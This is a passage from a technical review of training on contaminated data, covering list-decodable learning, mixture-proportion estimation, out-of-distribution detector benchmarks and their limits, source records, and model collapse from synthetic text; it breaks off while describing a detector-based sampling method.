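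### What a mixture cannot reveal

So far the developer has known what the target distribution looks like, but a pool of unlabelled samples does not contain this information. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the simplest case, a pool in which half the samples are real and the other half follow a shifted copy of the same distribution. The pool may show two clear clusters, but nothing in it shows which one is real.

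One suggested way around this problem is *list-decodable learning*, in which the learner may return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be nearly right. This can work even if the real samples are a small minority and an adversary chooses the others. Bad samples that resemble the real ones can bias the result only a little, while those that differ a lot form their own clusters, which the learner can separate.

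In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also has a small set of verified clean samples, which it uses to choose one answer from the list. Informally, the number of verified samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because each verified sample can rule out a fraction of the wrong ones. The learner can also build a list without verified samples, if k of them would have been enough to learn from. It draws about (1/p)^k random sets of k samples from the pool, where p is the share of the pool that is real, and computes an answer from each set. At least one set probably contains only real samples, in which case the list includes a good answer.

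These methods are designed for large shifts. When more than half of the pool is real, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an estimate of the average to within a constant multiple of the standard deviation. Pooling everything in the running example already gives a bias of at most 0.16 standard deviations, so the guarantee doesn't improve on pooling. Choosing between two candidate averages 0.16 standard deviations apart with 95% accuracy would take about 420 verified samples. With that many target samples, even unlimited correctly identified shifted samples would lower the squared error by less than 9%.

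Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can contain a much more accurate answer. For bell-curve data, an error of e standard deviations requires a list of about

L = exp(c × ln²(1/p) / e²)

candidates, where c is a constant, and this number does not depend on the number of measurements. About ln(L)/e² verified samples are then enough to choose one. Ignoring constants, if a tenth of the pool is real and the error may be 0.5, this is about 85 verified samples. Estimating 100 averages equally well from target samples alone would take 400. But the list would have more than a billion candidates, and the efficient algorithm needs at least e^L untrusted samples, so the result shows what is possible in theory and is no use for a real dataset of this kind.

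### How much of the pool is target data?

A developer with a clean reference sample might estimate only what share of the pool comes from the target distribution, without sorting individual samples. That share would be enough for the correction for known error rates described earlier. This task, called *mixture-proportion estimation*, has no unique answer without further assumptions. For example, a pool with 40% target samples could also be described as 30% target samples and 70% samples from another distribution, one-seventh of which are distributed exactly like the target samples.

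The usual remedy is to assume *irreducibility*, which means that the shifted distribution is not itself a mixture containing the target distribution. The true share is then the largest share of target data that fits the pool. As Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, explain, this largest share is the minimum, over all the inputs that occur in the target distribution, of

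density of the pool / density of the target distribution

The minimum is correct if there are places where target samples occur and shifted samples are vanishingly rare. Otherwise, it is too high.

Irreducibility holds in the running example, but only because of values so far to the left that no one will ever see a sample there. The shifted curve thins out relative to the target curve so slowly that it is still a tenth as dense 14 standard deviations below the target average. The lowest of 1,000 target samples would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below the average, where the shifted curve is 0.59 times as dense as the target curve. If 9% of the pool came from the target distribution, a method that used no values further out than this would estimate that 63% did. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that, even under irreducibility, any estimator can converge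 arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues also give cases where irreducibility fails outright. In a search for radioactive material, for instance, background radiation can cover all the energies that the material emits. They show that outside knowledge about part of the data can take the place of the assumption. If an expert knows how likely a sample of one particular kind is to come from the target distribution, then

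share of target samples = that probability × (density of the pool / density of the target distribution)

with both densities measured at samples of that kind. Their method uses such knowledge to discard some of the pool at random and then applies an existing estimator to the rest. The expert can also give only an upper limit on the probability for each kind of sample. With unlimited data, the resulting estimate is never worse than one that ignores the expert.

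The clean reference sample must also be up to date. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves this with two situations that produce identical unlabelled data. Suppose a detector gives high scores to 5% of the samples in an old clean reference set, but to 14.5% of a new pool. The target distribution may have changed so that unusual cases are now more common. Or the target distribution may be unchanged, and 10% of the pool may be foreign samples that look just like its unusual cases. No procedure can tell these situations apart without labels, yet the developer should keep the unusual samples in the first and remove many of them in the second.

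### Learning a detector from target samples alone

Most research on detectors considers a harder problem, in which the learner trains only on target samples and must later recognise shifted samples of an unknown kind. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if, with enough training samples, the learner comes close to the best detector available, for every pair of distributions under consideration.

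If the target and shifted distributions can be any pair, detection is not learnable, because the two may overlap. Where they overlap, a detector must trade false alarms against missed shifted samples, and the best balance depends on how many shifted samples will appear, which cannot be learned from target samples. Ruling out overlap is still not enough. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a fixed number of pixels allows only finitely many pictures, but the theorem does not guarantee that a practical number of training samples is enough.

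They also found that detection is learnable under some conditions. One example is when there are finitely many possible target distributions and, for each of them, a single detector does nearly as well as possible on both the target samples and every kind of shifted sample. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) replied in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this standard is stricter than necessary. Fang and colleagues require *uniform* learnability, in which the same number of training samples gives the desired accuracy for every pair of distributions. In *non-uniform* learnability, the learner still reaches the desired accuracy, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the distributions.

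| What the developer can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The groups do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known size separates them | yes | yes, if the target inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | yes | yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the target inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | no, with two or more measurements | no |
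| The same, and the target distribution has a density | yes | no |

The distinction matters in the second row, where no shifted sample can lie within a distance τ of a target input. The learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training sample and accept everything inside the balls. This never accepts a shifted sample, and the balls cover nearly all target cases as training samples are added. The number of balls needed depends on how widely the target inputs are spread, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every distribution.

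Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened one negative result with a counterexample to a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists and the set of possible detectors has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used in the older bound on target error. In the counterexample, the target distribution covers an interval except for one point, where all the shifted samples lie. The set of possible detectors has a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner cannot identify the missing point from any finite number of target samples. If the learner knows only that the groups do not overlap, and half of the new samples are shifted, no method can guarantee an expected error below 25%.

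All the positive results in the table assume that the groups do not overlap, so they do not apply to the running example, where the 53% limit holds for any number of training samples.

A developer with a contaminated training set has one advantage over the learners in these theorems, because the training set includes shifted samples, although they are unlabelled. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as learning from positive examples alone and cites an earlier proof that access to an unlabelled mixture makes a real difference. It shows that without the mixture, a finite VC dimension is not enough for a learner that must choose its rule from a given set of rules. The set must also let the learner avoid accepting too much. For every training sample, there must be a list of rules from the set that fit the sample, with a length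 fixed in advance. If any rule in the set that fits the sample rejects an input, only a small share of the list may accept that input.

### Correcting the training objective with an audit

If the aim is a good model, the developer may not need to sort the samples at all. Training depends on sums over the target samples, and a developer can estimate a sum without knowing every member of the group. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, developed a method of this kind. It needs two things:

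- a rough score between 0 and 1 for every sample in the pool, meant to indicate whether it is a target sample
- an audit, which gives the exact group of a randomly chosen part of the pool, between 10% and 20% in their main experiments with trained models.

The training objective is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of samples are. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs from different sets. To train a model, Gligić and Farahi compare the samples that the model generates with the target samples in the pool. This requires sums over the target samples only, which they estimate as

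sum over the pool of (score × similarity) + (pool size / audit size) × sum over the audit of ((true group − score) × similarity)

where the true group is 1 for a target sample and 0 for a shifted one. Similarities between two samples from the pool require further terms of the same type.

A random audit can correct a count based on scores. Suppose the scores in a pool of 1,000 samples add up to 700, which gives an estimate of 700 target samples. In a random audit of 100 of these samples, the scores add up to 68, but only 50 samples come from the target distribution. The scores are therefore too high by 18 per 100 samples, or 180 for the whole pool, and the corrected count is 700 − 180 = 520. Because the audit is random, the corrected count is right on average even if the scores are poor, though poor scores make it noisier.

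Gligić and Farahi compared the corrected objective with the uncorrected one and with training on the audited target samples alone.

| Task | Shifted share of the pool | Error, uncorrected MMD | Error, audited target samples only | Error, corrected MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a line (distance from the true intercept and slope) | 40% | 0.259 | 0.169 | 0.110 |
| Predicting the strength of concrete (squared error) | 60% | 0.98 | about 0.37 | 0.58 |
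| Generating handwritten digits (MMD²) | 80% | 0.046 | 0.0023 | 0.0037 |

The correction was always much better than using the contaminated pool as it was, but not always better than discarding everything outside the audit. In the digit experiment, it did better than discarding when at most half of the pool was shifted, but not when 80% was. Measuring digit quality by MMD also favours a method that minimises MMD. By another measure of image quality, two standard training methods did better than the corrected objective when Japanese characters contaminated the digits.

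The concrete experiment is closest to the problem of shifted samples. The target samples were concrete cured for 28 days, and the shifted samples were concrete cured for a week or less, which is weaker when made from the same ingredients. Gligić and Farahi removed the curing time from the data, so the two groups overlapped. The usual defences against outliers failed because the shifted samples are not extreme. With clean data, the squared error was about 0.15. The corrected objective's error rose to 0.47 when half of the pool was shifted, although the number of target samples stayed at 300. Training on the roughly 60 target samples in the audit gave an error of about 0.37.

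The method also differs from weighting in its aim, which is to reproduce the result of training on all the target samples in the pool and none of the shifted ones. Its gain therefore comes from target samples outside the audit, and the shifted samples contribute nothing. The same correction could in principle estimate T and S, the two group losses in the weighted objective. A developer could then use both groups without sorting the samples, but Gligić and Farahi did not test this.

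In the running example, an expert who examined each sample could tell whether it was shifted with at most 53% accuracy, so the audit would have to get exact labels from other evidence, such as a record of where each sample was collected.

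## How well do detectors and source records find shifted samples?

A developer can look for shifted samples in a training set with a detector, which examines the samples themselves, or with records of where each sample came from. Most of the large literature on detectors covers training a detector on clean target data alone and then using it to classify new inputs. Sorting a training set for weighting is a different task, because the set already mixes target and shifted samples.

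A mixed training set contains shifted samples to learn from, and its samples have labels. But a classifier trained on the whole set has learned from the shifted samples, so its outputs on them may no longer look unusual. To use an ordinary detector, the developer first needs a clean reference sample to train it on.

### How detectors score a sample

Most detectors give each input a score and flag the inputs on one side of a cut-off. The main types use different scores:

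- **Confidence.** A classifier gives each known class a probability, and the detector uses the highest one. A picture that is a cat with probability 0.98 passes as familiar, while one whose best guess has a probability of 0.40 looks suspicious.
- **Distance.** The last hidden layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *features*. The detector measures how far these lie from the features of target samples. The widely used Mahalanobis distance runs from the input to the nearest class average, and a deviation counts for more in directions where target samples vary little.
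- **Density.** A generative model estimates how probable each input is under the target distribution, and the detector flags improbable ones.

The standard measure of a detector is the share of shifted inputs it accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of target inputs. This is the miss rate ε at a false alarm rate of 5%. Papers call it FPR@95 because they count an accepted shifted input as a "false positive". Random guessing would give a miss rate of 95%.

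Many papers also report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the hospital studies, here used for how well a detector separates shifted inputs from target ones. In the running example, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of only 0.545, and it misses 93% of shifted samples at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### Benchmark results

Detectors do well when the shifted inputs look nothing like the target data, and much worse when they look similar. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an especially hard test from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark. The set has 50,000 photos, each supposedly showing one of 1,000 classes. An earlier review had failed to match 2,597 of them to any class. Annotators examined these again, using reverse image search and descriptions written by a language model, and found 655 that clearly showed something outside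 the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet lists as an electric ray.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. The best combination missed 64.4% of the 655 photos. Models that match pictures with text did better when the detector also had a list of names for things outside the 1,000 classes. The best of these combinations missed 51.2%, using a language model's list that included about 20 lookalikes for each class. With a list of the correct names for the 655 photos, the same model missed only 6.0%. Its features therefore contained enough information to find most of the photos, but the detector needed the right names to find them.

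For a more controlled test, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed 3.1 million small objects of 444 kinds as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks on four tasks, such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart, and tested how well 22 detectors flagged other objects. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. The ImageNet rows show the best of the 21 detectors for each dataset, all applied to the same classifier. The sorting machine results are for the best detector overall, averaged over tasks and networks.

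| Target data | Shifted data | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | photos of plants | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-1k | new classes, checked for overlap (NINCO) | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | the hardest earlier dataset (IN1k-OOD) | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-1k | the 655 photos from Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |
| Food on a sorting machine | unrelated photos from public datasets | 0.0% |
| Food on a sorting machine | non-food objects | 19.8% |
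| Food on a sorting machine | other foods | 35.7% |

These figures overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because the researchers chose the best one after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose in advance, and the ranking varies between datasets. On the sorting-machine images, the best detector was GRAM, which examines how activations in the network's intermediate layers vary together. The simplest confidence score missed 57% of even the unrelated photos. Methods that modify a network's activations before scoring, many of them developed on ImageNet, also did poorly.

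Krumpl and colleagues argue that a factory can't afford to throw away 5% of its good products. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector GRAM missed 54.6% of other foods and 36.9% of non-food objects. Some of its mistakes would be obvious to a person. For example, in a task with seven kinds of almond product, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets at a false alarm rate of 5%.

Most of these tests use new classes, but weighting is most useful when the shifted samples show the same task under slightly different conditions. So the results don't give the miss rate for, say, scans from a second hospital. A missed photo from Fi-ImageNet-1k would also harm training through its wrong label. If a detector missed 51% of the shifted samples in the running example, sorting would move the break-even point only from 64 to about 125 shifted samples.

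### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that improving the usual scores will not solve the problem. A confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and a distance score measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution.

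Their simplest example is a network that recognises airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It produces almost the same features for dogs as for cats, because its training never required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separates dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues divided the error of the Mahalanobis distance into parts:

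- **Indistinguishable features.** They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both target and shifted images, which a normal detector never gets to do. The amount by which its AUROC falls short of 1 is their estimate of the error that no detector using those features could avoid.
- **Irrelevant features.** They kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a given shifted dataset. On average, this raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points. The gain is out of reach in practice because the best combinations depend on the shifted data. Those chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.
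- **Other errors.** This is whatever remains. For vision transformers, a common type of image network, it was close to zero.

Low confidence can also come from an ambiguous target image, and a shifted image that looks clear can still score high. Some ImageNet photos show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Confidence scores separated these photos from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

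Density leaves out half of the likelihood ratio, although it seems closer to what a developer needs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with target samples from a bell curve centred on 0 and shifted samples from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact target curve flags values far from 0 on either side, although the shifted samples lie mostly on the right, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far to the left, ranks values as more likely to be shifted the further right they are. It reaches an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible. With the running example's shift of 0.16, the exact target curve gives an AUROC of 0.504.

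*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of this critique. It points out that the ideal detection score, the likelihood ratio, is unrelated to the classifier's task. In its ranking of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, those that best detected shifted inputs were often not the best at identifying avoidable prediction errors.

Other work suggests that some poor results come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's own training classes as shifted. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. The paper also found a gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to shifted samples, so it presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. A faulty benchmark can't explain the results on Fi-ImageNet-1k,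 where annotators checked every photo.

The estimate of unavoidable error also applies only to a linear classifier on the last layer's features. GRAM's success on the sorting-machine images suggests that earlier layers can retain useful information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on more varied data also helps, though even the largest model they tested had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features.

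Their argument is strongest for the mild shifts that matter for weighting. Developers usually want a classifier to give the same answer when a picture is noisy or comes from another hospital, so they design networks and training methods to ignore such differences. The better this works, the less the classifier's output reveals about where the picture came from. In a language test close to the weighting problem, the researchers showed a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another examples of the same task from a different dataset. Confidence scores missed more than 95% of these examples, no better than guessing.

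A common remedy, *outlier exposure*, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of known outliers. In one set of tests, it improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on mildly shifted pictures by more than 10%.

### Sorting data that is already mixed

The critique mainly concerns detectors that learn from target data alone. Some methods also learn from a mixed pool, which the literature calls "wild" data. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, developed one called SAL, short for Separate And Learn:

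1. Train a classifier on clean, labelled target samples.
2. For each sample in the pool, compute the *gradient*, the change in the classifier's parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that sample. The pool has no labels, so the classifier's own prediction stands in for the label.
3. Subtract the average gradient of the clean samples, and find the direction in which the remaining gradients are largest overall.
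4. Flag samples whose gradients reach far in that direction. The cut-off can be the level that 95% of clean samples stay below.
5. Train a detector to tell the clean samples from the flagged ones.

The method relies on shifted samples pulling the classifier in a common direction, which can't be seen from any single sample. Du and colleagues prove that the sorting step's miss rate and false alarm rate are bounded if the groups' gradients differ enough.

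*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) replaces steps 3 and 4. It takes the median of the pool's gradients for each parameter, compares it with the clean average, and removes the samples whose absence brings the two closest together. It repeats this until further removals make little difference.

The reported miss rates for Medix and SAL are much lower than those for detectors trained on target data alone. When Abbas and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, as the target data, the best target-only detector in their comparison missed 42.8% of shifted pictures, while Medix missed 5.4%. With CIFAR-10, the figures were 10.3% and 0.8%. Du and colleagues report that SAL missed 1.9% with CIFAR-100. An older method missed 7.8% in one study and 6.7% in the other, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable.

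These results come from favourable conditions. In the Medix experiments, half of each pool was shifted, and the shifted pictures came from clearly different collections, such as house numbers and textures. Abbas and colleagues also chose the method's settings to maximise detection performance, which a developer without known shifted samples couldn't do. The reported miss rates are for the final detector on test pictures, but weighting depends on how well the method sorts the pool. In one simulation, the sorting step had an error rate of 12.5%, even though the outliers were centred about 37 standard deviations from the nearest class centre and a simple limit on distance would have found them all.

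The theory behind Medix guarantees little for realistic mixtures. If π is the shifted share of the pool, the upper bound on the miss rate includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which is 1 or more when π is a third or less. The upper bound on the false alarm rate includes π/(1 − π), which reaches 1 when half of the pool is shifted. So there is no value of π for which the theory guarantees that both rates are below one half. The bounds are also for an ideal version of the filter that is too slow to compute.

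Neither study shows how well the methods work when target samples are scarce, which is when a developer most needs the shifted ones. Abbas and colleagues trained their first classifier on 25,000 labelled target pictures. With that many target samples in the running example, even perfectly sorted shifted samples could lower the squared error by less than 0.2%. The studies also don't use the labels that a mixed training set would provide, though gradients computed from those labels might also reveal samples labelled by another standard.

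### Choosing a cut-off with contaminated data

The developer also needs target samples to set the cut-off, and these may themselves include shifted ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied this problem for *conformal* detection, which compares a new sample's score with those of n reference samples:

p = (1 + number of reference samples with an equal or higher score) / (1 + n)

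The detector flags the sample if p is at most a chosen level, such as 0.02. With a clean reference set, the false alarm rate is then at most 2%, whatever detector produced the scores.

Contamination usually makes this procedure too cautious. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reference samples are shifted and that every shifted sample scores higher than every target sample. At the 0.02 level, the detector flags a new sample only if at most 19 reference samples score as high or higher. About 25 of the shifted reference samples score above a typical new shifted sample, so the detector catches only 39% of new shifted samples. With a clean reference set, it would catch them all. On nine real datasets, Bashari and colleagues found fewer false alarms than intended and often a substantial loss of detections.

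Removing all the highest-scoring reference samples removes unusual target samples along with shifted ones, so the cut-off drops too far and false alarms rise above the chosen level. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check a limited number of the highest-scoring samples, for example 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This improved detection, especially when the reference set contained few outliers and the developer wanted a low false alarm rate. The method works only if shifted samples tend to have high scores, which is least likely when the shift is mild.

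### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors keep adapting by storing the samples they flag and comparing new samples with them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that this can fail when a batch contains only target samples. The detector still stores the most unusual of them as shifted. Similar target samples then look more like shifted ones, so the detector stores more of those too.

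Suppose the probability that the next stored sample is wrong is a + bρ, where ρ is the share of wrong samples already stored. If b is below 1, this share settles at

a / (1 − b)

The measured value of b was about 0.95. Even if a is only 0.045, the share of wrong samples then settles at 90%.

In tests with few shifted samples arriving in bursts, more than 90% of the samples that the adaptive detector stored as shifted came from the target distribution. Its AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than without adaptation, and 0.114 lower in a repeat of the experiment with new random seeds. Comparing each candidate with a fixed clean reserve before storing it stopped the feedback from wrongly stored samples and kept their share below 12%. This check prevented harm but did not improve the ranking of samples.

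Leaving a detector unchanged can also lead to more false alarms. Detectors set to a false alarm rate of 10% on training data had a rate of 19.4% on new target data. Repeatedly sorting a training set and retraining the detector on the result creates the same kind of feedback loop, so the clean reference sample should stay separate throughout.

### When source records make sorting easy

A source record, such as the name of a hospital, device or dataset, can identify samples that no detector could tell apart, including those in the running example. It can also reveal a difference in labelling standards that does not affect the inputs.

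Such records take little effort to make during data collection. Krumpl and colleagues ran one kind of object through their machine at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so they knew which of 12 wheat varieties each picture showed without having to recognise it. Recovering this information later is much harder. The annotators of Fi-ImageNet-1k had several sources of evidence for each of the 2,597 photos they reviewed, but could not settle on a label for 980 of them.

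A record is most useful if it names whatever caused the shift. If two hospitals differ because of their scanners, the scanner model is more useful for identifying shifted samples than the hospital's name. Suppose an outside hospital provides 1,000 samples for the running example. Half come from the same type of scanner as the target samples and have no shift, and half have a shift of 0.32, so the average shift is 0.16. A developer who knows only the hospital can do no better than treat the samples as one group, worth about 38 target samples. If the developer also knows the scanner and the size of each shift, they can pool the 500 unshifted samples with the target samples and give the others a low weight. The outside samples are then worth about 510 target samples in total.

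### When source is a poor stand-in for shift

**Dataset names can misidentify both target and shifted samples.** The 655 photos in Fi-ImageNet-1k make up 1.3% of a validation set that researchers routinely treat as clean target data. Datasets meant to contain only new classes can also include target samples. Krumpl and colleagues mention a "hayfield" class that overlaps with ImageNet's "hay", and airplanes in pictures meant to show only sky.

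**A source can change over time.** A hospital may buy a new scanner or change its rules for recalling patients while its name in the records stays the same. Sample dates then help only if the developer knows when the change happened or can work that out from the data.

**Data from different sources may hardly differ.** A developer cannot tell from a hospital's name how far its patients are from the target distribution. Even the distance that Shen and colleagues measured between hospitals only modestly predicted how well a model would transfer. The developer still has to choose a weight, and should add a source with no shift to the target group.

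A sample's source may also be strongly correlated with its label, as in the mammography data. The source record then sorts the samples correctly, but weighting alone does not stop a model from using the source as a shortcut to predict the label.

If some samples lack a source record, the developer can put them in a separate group with its own weight so that they do not contaminate the target group. The developer can also train a classifier on the samples whose source is known and use it to sort the rest. Unlike ordinary detectors, this classifier learns from examples of shifted data.

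Such a classifier works only if the unrecorded samples resemble the recorded ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Samples that lost their records at random resemble the recorded ones, but samples from a source that never kept records may not.

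## What happens when the shifted samples are machine-generated text?

A developer can log everything its own model writes, but that record isn't attached to the text when users post it online. Anyone who collects training data from the web therefore gets human and synthetic text without labels. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists the usual responses: developers clean their data, set policies on synthetic text, watermark their models' output with a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can find, or ignore the problem.

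Generative models can get worse when developers repeatedly train new ones on the output of earlier ones, a problem called *model collapse*. Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, so rare words and facts tend to disappear first, and errors build up from one model to the next.

Here human text is the target group and synthetic text the shifted group, so α is the total weight on human text.

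### When the developer has the labels

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, studied a developer who trains a new model in every round, using n new real samples and m samples from the previous model. The real data from earlier rounds are gone, perhaps because a privacy law limits how long the developer may keep them. When the task is to estimate an average and the standard deviation is 1, the expected squared error after many rounds settles at

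(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) / (1 − (1 − α)²)

The numerator is the variance added in one round, and the denominator accounts for the errors inherited from earlier rounds. The table compares the best constant weight with pooling. It gives errors as multiples of 1/n, the error from using only the new real samples.

| Synthetic samples per real sample | Best α | Error at best α | α in pooled training | Error, pooled |
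|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.091 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.502 |

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best α is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. This follows from the condition for the oracle weight, α/n = (1 − α) × (1/m + δ²). The synthetic samples centre on the previous model's estimate, so δ² is that model's squared error, which is α/n at the best weight. Setting m = n then gives α = 1 − α², whose positive solution is the stated value. He et al. proved that the same weights are best in large samples for several kinds of regression, including logistic regression.

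The synthetic data help because the previous model retains information about real data that the developer no longer has. Keeping the real data would be better. A developer who kept the real samples from just one earlier round would have 2n real samples in total and an error of 0.5/n, lower than the 0.618/n from the best equal mix.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They analysed linear regression with synthetic labels that follow a different rule from the real ones. Write c² for the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. However large both groups become, an error of

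(1 − α)² × c²

remains. In pooled training, 1 − α is the synthetic share of the data. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau strong model collapse, and conclude that weighting cannot prevent it unless α approaches 1. (They use α for the synthetic group, so their best weight approaches 0. Their printed formula for it has the opposite limit, but their explanation and simulations both favour real data.)

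The plateau may be too low to notice. If 1% of the data is synthetic and c² is 1, the remaining error is 0.0001. With 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1, the error from limited data falls to that level only at a million samples. A well-chosen weight can also still help slightly. With 10,000 real samples, the same 100 inputs and unlimited synthetic data, the oracle weight is 0.99, which lowers the error by about 1% compared with real data alone.

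The two analyses do not conflict, because they make different assumptions about the shift. With equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, the oracle weight in the one-dimensional case is

α = (1 + nδ²) / (2 + nδ²)

He et al. assume that the previous model's only fault is sampling error. The squared error, δ², shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so nδ² stays at 0.618 and the best weight, α, stays the same. Dohmatob et al. assume a shift that more data does not reduce. With a constant shift of 0.16, the best α is 0.78 for 100 real samples, 0.96 for 1,000 and 0.996 for 10,000.

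Language models probably have both kinds of error. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors caused by finite training data from errors caused by a model's inability to represent the true distribution. Settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely words also cause a shift that more data would not remove. Dohmatob and colleagues tested pooling with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on simple children's stories. They found that moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected a plateau to follow, but the experiment did not reach a clear one.

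### How much human data is enough?

Seddik and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there should be considerably less synthetic data than original data. In *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026), Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues gave a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. They model the text generator as a list of probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes. In every round, the developer adds human and synthetic samples to a growing pool in a constant ratio and retrains on all of it.

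The required ratio depends on r, the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. If the model fits its training data perfectly and generates outcomes with exactly the probabilities it has learned, the condition requires more than

2/r²

human samples for each synthetic one. For a fair coin, that is more than eight. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, it is more than 20,000. Many words are far rarer than that, so no developer of a language model could meet the condition.

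Marchi and colleagues call their result a minimum, but it shows only that this much human data is enough, not that less would fail. In the case just described, their equation moves the model towards the human distribution at any positive ratio. They report no experiments on how much human data a real model needs.

### When the labels are missing

A developer without labels showing which samples are machine-generated can still train on all of them together. Turgeman and Tirer (November 2026) analysed this approach for bell-curve data in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. Each round adds a mixture of real samples and samples from the current model, and the developer fits one curve to everything collected so far. If the real share of each new batch stays above zero, however small, the fitted curve eventually approaches the true one. If the developer never adds real data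 after the first round, the squared error of the estimated average at most doubles.

Convergence may be extremely slow, however. Write g for the generated share of each batch and N for the total number of samples. The squared error of the average shrinks in proportion to

- 1/N if g is below one half
- 1/N^(2(1 − g)) if g is above one half.

Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data at g = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ times as much at g = 0.99. In one calculation with g = 0.9, a pool of a million samples contained about 100,000 real ones but was only as accurate as about 100 real samples alone. Perfect detection of the generated samples would recover that loss. When generated samples are a minority, the gain from detection stays bounded as the pool grows.

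These results assume that the model has no lasting bias. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10 pictures, and it eventually stopped improving when a large share of the training pictures were generated.

The site that hosts a page gives some information about whether its text is machine-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text are becoming more common. About four-fifths of the increase came from peripheral sites, which have few links to well-connected ones. Pages on the most central sites were the least likely to contain such text.

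The date of collection can also indicate whether a sample is synthetic. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) proves that weighting all samples equally is not always best when later rounds contain a lot of synthetic data, and it considers giving extra weight to the first round, which is entirely real. If every later sample is synthetic, those samples add noise but no new information about the true distribution.

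### Sampling with a detector

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tried to recover the missing labels with a detector. Their method does not divide the data into two groups and choose an α. It gives each text its own probability of entering the training set:

1. **Train a detector.** They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model with 150 million parameters, on human texts from 10 domains and texts from 27 language models. Its AUROC was 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on four new domains with GPT-4 as the new generator.
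2. **Score the pool.** For each text, the detector estimates the probability q that a machine wrote it.
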